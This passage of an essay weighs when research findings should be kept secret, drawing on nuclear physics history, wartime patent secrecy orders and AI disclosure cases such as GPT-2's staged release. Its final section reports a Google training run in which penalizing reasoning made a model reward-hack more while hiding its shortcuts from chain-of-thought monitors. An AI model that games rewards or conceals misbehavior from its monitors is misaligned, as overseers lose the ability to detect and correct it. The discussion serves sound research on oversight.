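Other readers filled in what Smyth had left out. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar but not on the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind the report and turned their notes into a book. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, they submitted it in 1946, but security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and officials persuaded them to drop a discussion of implosion. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled describing the report to fellow inmates in a Moscow prison. One of them, the biologist Nikolai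 Timofeev-Ressovsky, had known nothing about the bomb but supplied parts Solzhenitsyn had forgotten. Morland used the same kind of reasoning, with a wider range of public sources, to write his article on the hydrogen bomb.

### The attempt to stop publication on fission

Leo Szilard began worrying about chain reactions in 1933, years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that British physicists received the proposal coolly. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was in the forms he was then considering, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

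The discovery of fission gave Szilard a better argument for secrecy. If a splitting uranium atom released more than one neutron, each neutron might split another atom, and the reaction could grow into an explosion. When he told Enrico Fermi at Columbia that they should keep the work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to stop. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

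By then Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, but after a long argument Fermi agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to hold them. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Szilard's, cabled the French group to propose that physicists submit papers as usual, to establish who was first, but that journals delay printing them. Meanwhile laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, as did a group in Washington that had seen neutrons from uranium. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that it could work.

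Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's results. Szilard explained that those results were harmless because the neutrons came out seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot still decided to publish.

Weart gives several reasons for the French refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group expected power stations long before bombs, and needed to be first in order to raise money for them. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. They also thought copies of the papers passed among four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. These reasons had some merit, though the French might have found the plan more plausible if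 Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true number is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and some in the Soviet Union may have done so for the same reason. Weart concludes that publication started official research programs in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

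Withholding worked better in 1940, partly because Szilard began with papers he could control. In February he asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own reactor calculations. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the graphite measurement, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, took Szilard's side. In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later called plutonium, that would also undergo fission.

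On June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They hadn't connected their work with fission. Complaints, some from as far away as Britain, helped Gregory Breit persuade journal editors to accept his review committee. When authors judge their own papers, they will miss dangers they don't know to look for, which is a good reason to have a committee review neighboring work as well.

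### What the silence gave away

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron to set it off, and the Americans did not respond. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's assistant, later recalled that this silence helped convince the Soviets that America was working on a bomb, according to a quotation on the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books. During the war Flerov found that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

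It is doubtful that the letter started the Soviet bomb program, though people often tell the story that way. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, doubted that it would have made a difference by itself. A spy had already sent Moscow a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible. According to another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, Beria was the first to tell Stalin of the Allied plans, in early 1942. Stalin approved a small research project that September, after further intelligence about German work.

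Flerov's reasoning was sound whatever became of his letter, because withholding a whole subject is much easier to notice than withholding one result. Suppose physicists normally publish four papers a month on a subject, at random times. The chance of seeing none for two months is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. A reader who had thought it only 1 percent likely that someone was suppressing papers should now think it about 97 percent likely. Now suppose one laboratory, which usually publishes two papers a year on a narrower topic, stops. Two months without a paper is normal at that rate, so the reader's estimate should rise from 1 percent to only 1.4 percent.

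The calculation assumes the silence had no other explanation. American physicists might have stopped publishing because they had all gone to work on radar, and Flerov could not have ruled that out from the journals alone. Silence also reveals much less than a spy does. Flerov could infer from it that the Americans took the bomb seriously, but not that graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans never learned that graphite would work, so the silence probably did more good than harm during the war.

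An announcement can reveal as much as silence does. Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb project in the summer of 1949, and Beria did nothing about it. President Truman announced the American project on January 31, 1950, and by the end of February Stalin had signed decrees to begin a Soviet one.

### Why a wide category is harder to guard

A rule that covers a whole subject increases the number of people who know secrets. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. Dean estimated that 150 Americans knew how to make the bomb in 1950. With that many people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 14 percent. With 5,000, it is over 99 percent.

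People are also likely to be less careful with secrets when they handle many that seem trivial. A commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported unanimously in March 1997. By Moynihan's figures, officials created about 400,000 new secrets a year at the Top Secret level, which the rules reserve for information that could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. It is hard to believe that all 400,000 met that standard, and people who doubt it have less reason to handle them carefully. The commission accepted that the government must protect some information, such as details of weapon designs, but concluded that it would do so better if it kept fewer secrets overall. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can count the leaks that go unnoticed.

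The commission's work also led to the release of the Venona files, Soviet spy cables that American codebreakers had begun to read in the 1940s. Soviet officials had learned of the codebreaking long before the American public did. The government had chosen not to prosecute many of the spies because a trial would have revealed what it knew. Hall was never tried, and The Nation describes the long-standing puzzle of how he and his brother, an Air Force rocket designer, stayed at large through the 1950s.

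The Manhattan Project tried to limit the damage from leaks by telling people only what they needed for their own jobs, a practice called compartmentalization. Quist traces it to civilian science administrators in 1940, who wanted to convince the armed services that scientists could keep secrets. Compartmentalization delayed the work at least once and may have contributed to a near-accident with uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It also could not stop Fuchs, who needed to know how the bomb worked because he was helping to design it.

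A wide category still has the advantage of making the important facts harder to pick out. A narrow list of secrets shows anyone who obtains it which facts matter most, much as the sentence cut from the Smyth Report could have done. But a wide category helps only against people who see the list and not the contents. It would not have helped against Fuchs and Hall, who knew which facts were important.

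### Leaks from AI companies

AI companies can guard a model more easily than a finding. They can limit how quickly data leaves their computers and look for unusual transfers, but neither measure stops an employee from telling someone about a finding.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Ding had copied material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Both cases involved commercial secrets, not findings that the companies thought too dangerous to publish, but a dangerous finding would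 pass through the same laptops and discussions unless the company handled it separately.

Employees who change jobs take what they know with them. California, where the largest American AI companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Trade secret law still applies to departing employees, and xAI relied on it in August 2025 when it sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. But it is much harder to prove that someone used a remembered idea. A researcher who knows that an approach worked can steer a new team toward it without saying why, and the team will save time much as Kurchatov's staff did.

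Silence is harder to interpret in AI than it was in nuclear physics. Companies keep many training methods to themselves for commercial reasons, so one missing paper reveals little. A sudden halt across several companies is easier to notice, and rumors about encryption were circulating before the companies announced anything in 2026. Someone also has to explain a pause to the people whose work it stops, so even researchers who never see the dangerous result learn which subject it concerns and that someone in the government took it seriously.

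## Chilling effects: the research that stops

Leaks and rediscovery limit what secrecy can achieve. Premise 4 is that silence does less harm than it prevents. The harm it does includes both the loss of the findings a rule covers and a chilling effect on research the rule doesn't forbid.

### How a rule stops work it does not forbid

Suppose a researcher sees a 3 percent chance that a project will turn out to be unlawful, and that a prosecution would harm them 100 times as much as the project would benefit them. The expected harm is then three times the benefit, so they drop the project. If a hundred researchers do the same, society loses 97 lawful projects to prevent three unlawful ones. If each could first ask whether their project was lawful and get a quick, correct answer, the 97 would go ahead.

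Under the Atomic Energy Act, outsiders had difficulty asking whether something was secret. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who had helped run the declassification program, explained in *Physics Today* in November 1950 that officials couldn't define the secret information accurately without revealing some of it. The guide reviewers used to judge papers was also secret. Outsiders could submit a technical paper for review if they had good reason to think it contained classified information. But if they wrote a more general article about the atomic program, the Commission consistently refused to comment, because a comment might reveal secret information.

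Companies also had a commercial reason not to ask for permission. In 1964 the Commission drafted its plan to require permits for sharing privately generated nuclear data. According to Hewlett's account, which the House Committee on Government Operations printed, industry representatives worried that applicants would have to give the Commission a great deal of commercial information. In their experience, the Commission had not always kept such information from competitors.

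A category rule chills research more than case-by-case review does, because researchers have to work out for themselves whether the rule covers their work, and they face the penalty if they get it wrong. Under review, an official tells them what to keep secret. Officials could help by defining the category sharply, but the Commission's staff resisted that in 1967 for fear of loopholes. Case-by-case review can also frighten researchers when its scope is unclear, as Meyer's letter to the cryptographers showed.

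The loss is hard to see because nobody keeps a list of experiments that people decided against. A physicist who moves from reactors to particle accelerators still publishes papers, so a publication count doesn't show the missing reactor research. Nobody can say what the AI companies' researchers would have found during the pause in code-breaking work reported in 2026. People also get used to restrictions. Quist thinks peacetime controls seemed less strange to American scientists because so many had worked in secret during the war. A shortage of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a rule does little harm.

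### What wartime secrecy orders did to firms

The best evidence comes from *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), a study of the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued on patent applications during the Second World War. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering inventions as varied as radar, cipher machines and synthetic rubber. About one application in 25 received an order, compared with roughly one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all of the orders at once. The main exceptions were patents from the atomic bomb project, which Gross left out of the analysis.

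A direct comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Gross instead relied on the fact that secrecy ended for all the applications at the same time, so one from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy did damage, the early applications should have fared worse than the late ones, each measured against open patents from the same field and year. Of the secret applications, 8,475 could be identified from archives, and 6,353 of those had become patents by 1979. Gross also had a comparison group of 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

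The first outcome was whether later patents cited the secret ones, a rough sign that somebody had built on them. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came from citations by other parties. Firms cited their own secret inventions as usual, so the loss probably fell on people who couldn't read about them. The gap was concentrated in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded. People eventually took up the inventions, but an early round of follow-on work appears to be missing.

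Withholding information caused that loss, which would have occurred even if nobody had been afraid. Gross's second test comes closer to measuring a chilling effect. It measures whether firms that had patented in a technology before 1940, and received at least one secrecy order in it during the war, still patented in it afterwards.

| Firms | Fall in 1946–50 | Fall in 1951–55 | Fall in 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
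| All | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Without wartime research contracts | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| With wartime research contracts | None detected | None detected | None detected |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | None detected | None detected | None detected |

The figures show how many percentage points the chance of patenting in the technology fell for each additional 10 percent of a firm's wartime applications that had received orders. In the late 1940s, a small firm with half its applications under orders was about 27 points less likely to patent in the technology than a similar firm with a tenth under orders. Firms that went on to receive many orders had not been leaving these fields before the war. The effect was still visible 15 years after the orders ended.

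Some firms may have gone on inventing and kept the results as trade secrets rather than patenting them. Gross thinks it more likely that they cut back on research, because he would expect large firms to switch to trade secrets, and small firms reacted most. Fear was probably not their only motive, since a firm that had moved its engineers to other work during the war would have had to pay to move them back.

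The orders also kept products off the market. Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, had more secrecy orders than any other company in the industry. Gross searched its catalogs for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

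The secrecy orders also had a benefit, since they seem to have kept the inventions hidden. New technical words from secret patents stayed rare in books and other patents until 1945, then suddenly became more common. The total loss may also have been modest, since the fields with the most orders grew quickly before and after the war, but this is uncertain because Gross had no clean comparison for whole fields.

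The study doesn't test a category rule. Each order named a particular application, so a firm knew exactly what it had to keep secret, and many firms left the field anyway. A category rule gives less warning and covers people who never apply for a patent, so it would probably drive away at least as many. However, a firm that has already lost an invention to an order may react more strongly than one that has only read the law.

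### Nuclear scientists ask what is free

Evidence about the Atomic Energy Act itself comes mostly from testimony. Physicists objected to peacetime controls before the Act passed, and Enrico Fermi warned that the country would lose its scientific lead "unless research is free and outside of control". In November 1945, General Groves asked seven project scientists under the physicist Richard Tolman what to declassify, and they gave similar advice. They thought close control was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but they expected it to weaken the country "disastrously", perhaps twenty years later. On this view, whether premise 4 holds depends on how long the secrecy lasts.

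Once the Act was in force, researchers often couldn't tell what they were allowed to publish, or even discuss. By 1948 critics were urging the Commission to publish detailed catalogs of the kinds of data that were not secret. They said scientists lived in fear that publishing any finding might break the law.

Tolman's committee had anticipated the request. In January 1946 it advised releasing certain whole fields, so that nobody would need to clear each paper in them. According to Manley, the government did not officially recognize any field as free until September 1948, because of a "panicky attitude" toward anything connected with the atom. The Commission then sent out a bulletin listing the open areas, but marked it "Official Use Only". The bulletin helped the Commission's own laboratories. In 1949 they and other contractors released about 60 percent of the 1,250 declassified papers without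 going through the central office. It was much less useful to university physicists outside the program, who needed a list more.

Complaints continued after Congress rewrote the Act in 1954. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1957 that only the declassification officials knew for certain what was free of restrictions. "Outsiders dare not publish an original thought", he said, and teachers had to stick to basic knowledge and material they knew was declassified. V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, testified that secret reactor technology should have been a "happy hunting ground" for inventors but had produced few patentable ideas. He blamed secrecy for part of this and the Act's unusual patent rules for the rest.

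These witnesses wanted fewer controls, and none of them counted abandoned projects. Kenyon also acknowledged that the Commission had begun to release data "by the shovelful". Their account is still believable, because Manley had worked inside the system and described the same obstacles. By his account, a general article by a Commission employee might pass through as many as a dozen offices and several outside agencies and then reach the President, "if it has not expired along the route". An author who knew this might well decide not to write the article.

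### Private fusion and enrichment

The record of private companies is more mixed. Laser fusion uses lasers to compress small fuel pellets until their atoms fuse and release energy. John Nuckolls had worked on it in secret at Livermore. In the late 1960s, according to Inverse, the former weapons physicist Keith Brueckner began filing patents on an optimistic version of the idea. Brueckner's company was part of KMS Industries, the Michigan firm that the Commission bound to secrecy with an unpaid contract.

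The company kept working under these terms. Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) reported that its researchers had compressed pellets with lasers and detected what they believed were fusion neutrons. Brueckner's patent applications also loosened the secrecy by leading the government to declassify Nuckolls's earliest work. KMS Fusion later fell apart after achieving much less than Brueckner had promised, but secrecy was probably not the main cause. The historian Wellerstein told Inverse that early-1970s plans for laser fusion power plants assumed the process was a lot easier than it is.

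Brueckner had also led a review of laser fusion for the Commission, so he knew better than most outsiders what the rule covered and whom to ask. His case can't show how many physicists without his connections never started such research. Even the history of the research that did take place is hard to recover. Scienceline (2015) described Wellerstein piecing it together from freedom of information requests and recently declassified papers.

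In uranium enrichment, four companies gave up centrifuge research at the Commission's request. The government was less strict about most other methods of separating isotopes. Under notices from 1967 and 1972, private researchers could work openly until a method showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of bomb material. Researchers no longer had to fear breaking the law when they started a project. But their work would become secret just as it began to succeed, which must have made it harder to attract investors who hoped to sell the result.

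### Caution without a law

People can chill their own field without a law. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members work on preventing engineered pandemics. They are cautious about what they say, especially online, because a detailed discussion of how a pandemic could start might help someone cause one. One member published an account of how this caution had affected the group's thinking.

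Senior people disagreed about what counted as an information hazard, and they couldn't easily explain their judgments, because an explanation might spread the dangerous detail. This made it hard for newcomers to learn what to withhold. Newcomers also had career reasons to be cautious, since one funder, Open Philanthropy, had particularly strict views and effectively controlled entry to the field. Its staff had little time for the private conversations in which newcomers might have learned its reasoning or challenged it.

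A researcher quoted in the account said that some junior members fixed on a short list of projects that everyone considered approved and safe. People kept asking this researcher whether they would work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, although there were many other defensive ideas to explore. Much of the lost thinking was therefore about defense, which the caution was meant to protect.

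The caution also made it hard to check the approved ideas. Powered respirators for 80 million people, about 1 percent of the world's population, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and they last only about five years. A government needs to know which pathogens would make ordinary masks inadequate to decide whether that is worth the money, but advocates were reluctant to describe them. A professor sympathetic to the movement couldn't see how its members expected to solve a problem without discussing its nature.

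The evidence is thin. It consists of one member's account and a few mostly anonymous comments, with no measure of the group's work before the caution set in. A grantmaker who replied agreed that the field was opaque, but thought information hazards were only one cause, along with the time publishing takes and organizations' worries about donors and public relations. The author's proposed remedies included a manual, a private forum and a hotline where newcomers could ask a trusted person whether an idea was safe to discuss. The hotline would answer people who asked before publishing, which the Commission refused to do for outsiders. Because the answer would be private, it could be given without revealing to anyone else which idea was dangerous, unlike a public ruling.

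### The case for closed laboratories

Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that science continues inside classified institutions. The Manhattan Project built two kinds of atomic bomb in about three years. GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography before anyone outside did, and Livermore had the idea of laser fusion before Brueckner. Closed institutions also follow some of the practices of open science. Weapons laboratories circulate classified reports and criticize one another's designs, and the NSA has had its own technical journal since the 1950s.

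Gross's results give this reply some statistical support. Firms with wartime research contracts did not measurably abandon the fields where they had received secrecy orders, and other inventors cited their secret patents as often as expected. One reason may be that contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with "reliable and responsible persons", such as military suppliers. They could also sell what they made to the government. But the estimates for contractors are too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss.

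A closed circle works best for the people inside it. The same orders that did contractors little visible harm drove small firms out, and the nuclear rules burdened universities and private inventors most. Even insiders lose something when officials divide the circle into too many compartments. Quist reports that the secretary of the wartime research committee that introduced compartmentalization later concluded that such rigid compartmentalization was unnecessary. GCHQ's slow search for a practical cipher suggests the same.

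Closed research is therefore a better remedy for the research lost to secrecy when the useful experts are few and the government can pay them and give them security clearances than when good ideas may come from thousands of strangers, most of whom nobody would think to invite.

### Intended and unintended losses

Secrecy rules are meant to stop some research. If a company gives up a cheap, easily hidden way to make bomb material, the rule has worked, even if the company loses money. But nobody is safer if a professor leaves a harmless topic out of a reactor course. When Representative McCloskey accused the Department of Energy of trying to chill scientists with the threat of prosecution, its lawyer Eric Fygi replied that this might describe "a result of consequences, but not any deliberate policy". To judge premise 4, we would need to know how much of the chilling effect the policy required.

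One way to detect a chilling effect is to look at research just outside what a rule covers. If a rule covers the design of enrichment machines, a fall in work on ordinary high-speed bearings after it takes effect would suggest an unintended loss. Comparison with a similar country without the rule would help, because research also changes for other reasons, such as funding and fashion.

For work inside the boundary, reviewers could open a random sample of withheld findings after ten years and judge how many had ever been dangerous. The Tolman committee made a rougher judgment of this kind when it sorted wartime information into what officials could release at once, what could wait on world events, and what should stay secret until the threat of atomic war receded. The sample would miss ideas that people never wrote down, but an office that answered questions about the boundary could help with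 those by recording what people asked. If it told nine out of ten people that their work was unrestricted, the work of many who never asked was probably unrestricted too.

Gross's comparison group separates the effect of secrecy from the effect of review. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open received as many later citations as expected, whether they dated from early or late in the war, so review alone did no detectable harm to the work that followed. That favors case-by-case review, but most inventors probably never knew that officials were considering their applications, because examiners passed them to the defense agencies internally. Researchers who know that an official will read their work may still avoid the subject. Testing for that would require comparing what they choose to study before and after they learn of the review.

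## When an AI researcher should withhold a finding

Lawmakers write a category rule before they know what people will discover. A researcher who already has a result can judge that result by itself. The record of nuclear physics, cryptography and software flaws suggests five questions to ask about it, in this order:

1. Who could do harm with the finding, and how much?
2. How much does it add to what those people already have?
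3. How soon will others find it?
4. What do defenders gain from knowing it, and how long do they need to act?
5. Would limited disclosure keep most of the benefit?

This order saves work because the researcher can publish without considering the rest if nobody could do serious harm with the finding, or if the people who could already have what they need. The researcher has to consider rediscovery and defense together, because a delay helps only if the secret lasts until defenders have finished. In the earlier calculation with four rival groups, the secret was likely to last through a 90-day repair but not a two-year one. Limited disclosure comes last because a researcher can't decide what to leave out, or whom to tell, without knowing who is dangerous and what defenders need.

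By this test the American physicists were right to withhold the graphite measurement in 1940. It could have helped Germany toward a bomb, German scientists lacked it and did not find it for themselves, and publishing it would have given nobody a defense. Selected colleagues could still use the measurement while it was withheld from publication. The case for withholding Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb is much weaker. If the Argonne physicists were right that any competent physicist who worked on the problem would reach the same ideas, the article added little to what a dangerous government could already do.

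The harm a finding could do is hard to estimate in advance. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, suggests asking how many people the harm would affect, how soon it could happen, how much skill causing it would take, and whether anyone could trace or repair it. The skill required tends to fall as people turn research into ready-made software, so a finding that only experts can misuse now may be usable by amateurs within a few years.

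### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research increases misuse and when it reduces it. Much of the test above comes from their answer, which is that publication can help both the people who want to misuse a technology and the people who want to stop them, so the result depends on which side gains more.

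Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from one another. They also gain little if they can't understand it or don't have the money and equipment to use it. The people who gain most are therefore those who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

Researchers can change who falls in that zone by choosing what to publish. A scientific insight mostly helps strong teams that had nearly reached it. Code mostly helps weaker teams, because strong ones can write their own from the paper. A trained model's weights help people who can't afford to train one.

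How much disclosure helps defenders also depends on how many people will start working on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Disclosing nuclear engineering findings does little for defenders. A centrifuge blueprint, for example, helps a country build bombs but doesn't help anyone protect people from them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published, including results that all of them would have preferred to hold back. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

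This seems to conflict with asking how soon others will find the result, but the two are compatible if we distinguish hostile discoverers from friendly ones. A hostile agency's chance of making the discovery doesn't depend on what responsible researchers do, so it belongs in the estimate of how long a secret will last. A friendly laboratory that is about to publish can be asked to wait, as Szilard asked Joliot, so a researcher who learns of its plans should contact it before treating them as a reason to publish.

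The framework covers only the effect of publication on security and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, so a paper can make attacks somewhat more likely and still be worth publishing. It also deals mainly with deliberate misuse, although Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that similar reasoning applies to people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of safety. For AI, those cases may matter more than deliberate misuse, since much of the worry about capability findings concerns developers in a hurry.

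### Why software flaws are a poor guide

People who find a software flaw usually tell its maker first and the public later. AI researchers borrowed this practice, along with the arguments that attackers will find the flaw anyway and that defenders need to know about it. Shevlane and Dafoe accept these arguments for software. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so keeping one secret gives less protection.

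They doubt that this holds for much AI research, because AI can imitate people and so interfere with ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing one another by voice. No software update can change that habit. Software that detected fake voices might work in principle, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag real people.

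The same problem arose with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He came from computer security, where people expect such disclosures, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their argument is persuasive for fake voices and fake news, but less so for mistakes in how companies train their models, because a few developers can correct those centrally, as a software company fixes a bug.

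### Limited disclosure and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but did not release the weights of its larger versions. The company feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Using a term from computer security, it called its plan to release the model in stages "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

Staged release is one of several kinds of limited disclosure. Hagendorff ranks what researchers can release on an eight-step scale, from a bare idea to a ready-made product. The steps between include pseudocode (an outline of a program), training data and trained models. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that few laboratories released everything in any case, often for practical and commercial reasons.

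Some critics thought OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was futile, or a way to get publicity. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said the dangers were a reason to release it, so that researchers could study them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that delays in computer security often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI's had lasted several.

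Others said GPT-2 was harmless because its text was hard to steer toward a chosen topic. Later models soon became easier to steer, partly because they accepted instructions such as an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge the line of work a paper belongs to, including the improvements likely to follow, instead of one model's weaknesses.

OpenAI released larger versions during 2019 and the full model that November, nine months after the announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't settle whether the delay was necessary, since the model may not have been very useful for misuse, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed because fake text is hard to spot. The replication suggests that the delay couldn't have held back a determined group for long, but the delay gave researchers some time to study how to detect machine-written text,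 with little downside. For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through its own servers, which helped its business as well as its efforts to limit misuse.

Companies still release models in stages. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, it limited access to trusted cybersecurity defenders and promised a wider release once it had improved its safeguards, according to Caixin's *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防“越狱”* (2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google did much the same with that model a month later. These delays have a clearer purpose than GPT-2's did in 2019, because defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and nobody had a comparable repair to make then.

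### A training method that raises capability

Suppose a researcher finds a way to halve the cost of training a model of a given ability. This could do harm even without an attacker. Every developer who learns the method, including the least cautious, can afford to train a more capable model, and everyone has less time to work out how to control such models. Groups that have plenty of chips and engineers but hadn't thought of the method would gain the most.

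Defenders gain little from the details of the method. Governments and safety researchers would benefit from knowing that training had become cheaper, because they need to know how many groups can build dangerous systems. The researcher can tell them this privately and leave out the method. Rivals would learn from a public announcement, even one without details, that a large saving was possible and worth looking for.

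The test therefore favors withholding large gains of this kind. Rediscovery is a serious objection, since several companies are likely to be searching for the same savings, and a secret that lasts two months achieves little. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that less openness could leave control over AI with a few wealthy groups and nations. A company may also use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep a commercial advantage. These objections are strongest for small improvements, which aren't worth hiding. The decision matters most in universities and small laboratories, because large companies already have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret.

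### A measurement of a dangerous capability

If a test shows that a model can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, researchers can separate the result from the dangerous details. The result is useful to governments, customers and the people who would defend against an attack. The dangerous part is usually the record of what the model wrote, and sometimes the exact questions that prompted it. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because developers could train models on them.

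Limited disclosure works well here. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It also has sections on testing by outsiders. Readers of such a report can learn how worried to be without getting usable instructions for causing harm.

Even a result published without details is an attention hazard, since an attacker can learn from it which model to try. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the researcher can warn the company and wait while it adds safeguards. That doesn't work for a model whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies. In that case the early warning should go to whoever can protect the likely targets, and the public may have to wait longer for the details.

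### An alignment technique that also speeds capability work

Many methods for making models behave as intended also make them more useful. Training on human feedback, which adjusts a model using people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of alignment research and then helped turn language models into popular products. A researcher who publishes a technique like this for its safety benefit also gives others a way to make their models more useful.

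Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is a recent example of a finding that could serve both purposes. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding some of its behavior, and the paper introduces a way to measure which pressures in this training make a trait more or less common. Apollo, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, wants to find the pressures that produce misaligned traits so that developers can remove them. A developer could presumably use the same measurements to make commercially useful traits more common. Apollo published the work on December 3 with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

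It is usually better to publish a safety technique, because it protects only the models whose developers know about it. The exception is a technique that also greatly speeds up capability work and that only a few developers could use. Its discoverer could share it directly with those developers instead and preserve most of the safety benefit.

### A safety failure: Google's penalty on written reasoning

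Current models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch misbehavior. One common kind is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's report about a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was also applied to the written reasoning.

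The penalty could reduce shortcuts or teach the model to stop mentioning them. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and that hacking itself rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of hacking.

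| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Someone who judged the model by how often it used hacking-related words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google was analyzing a single small run that it had not planned as an experiment and that led to no production model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

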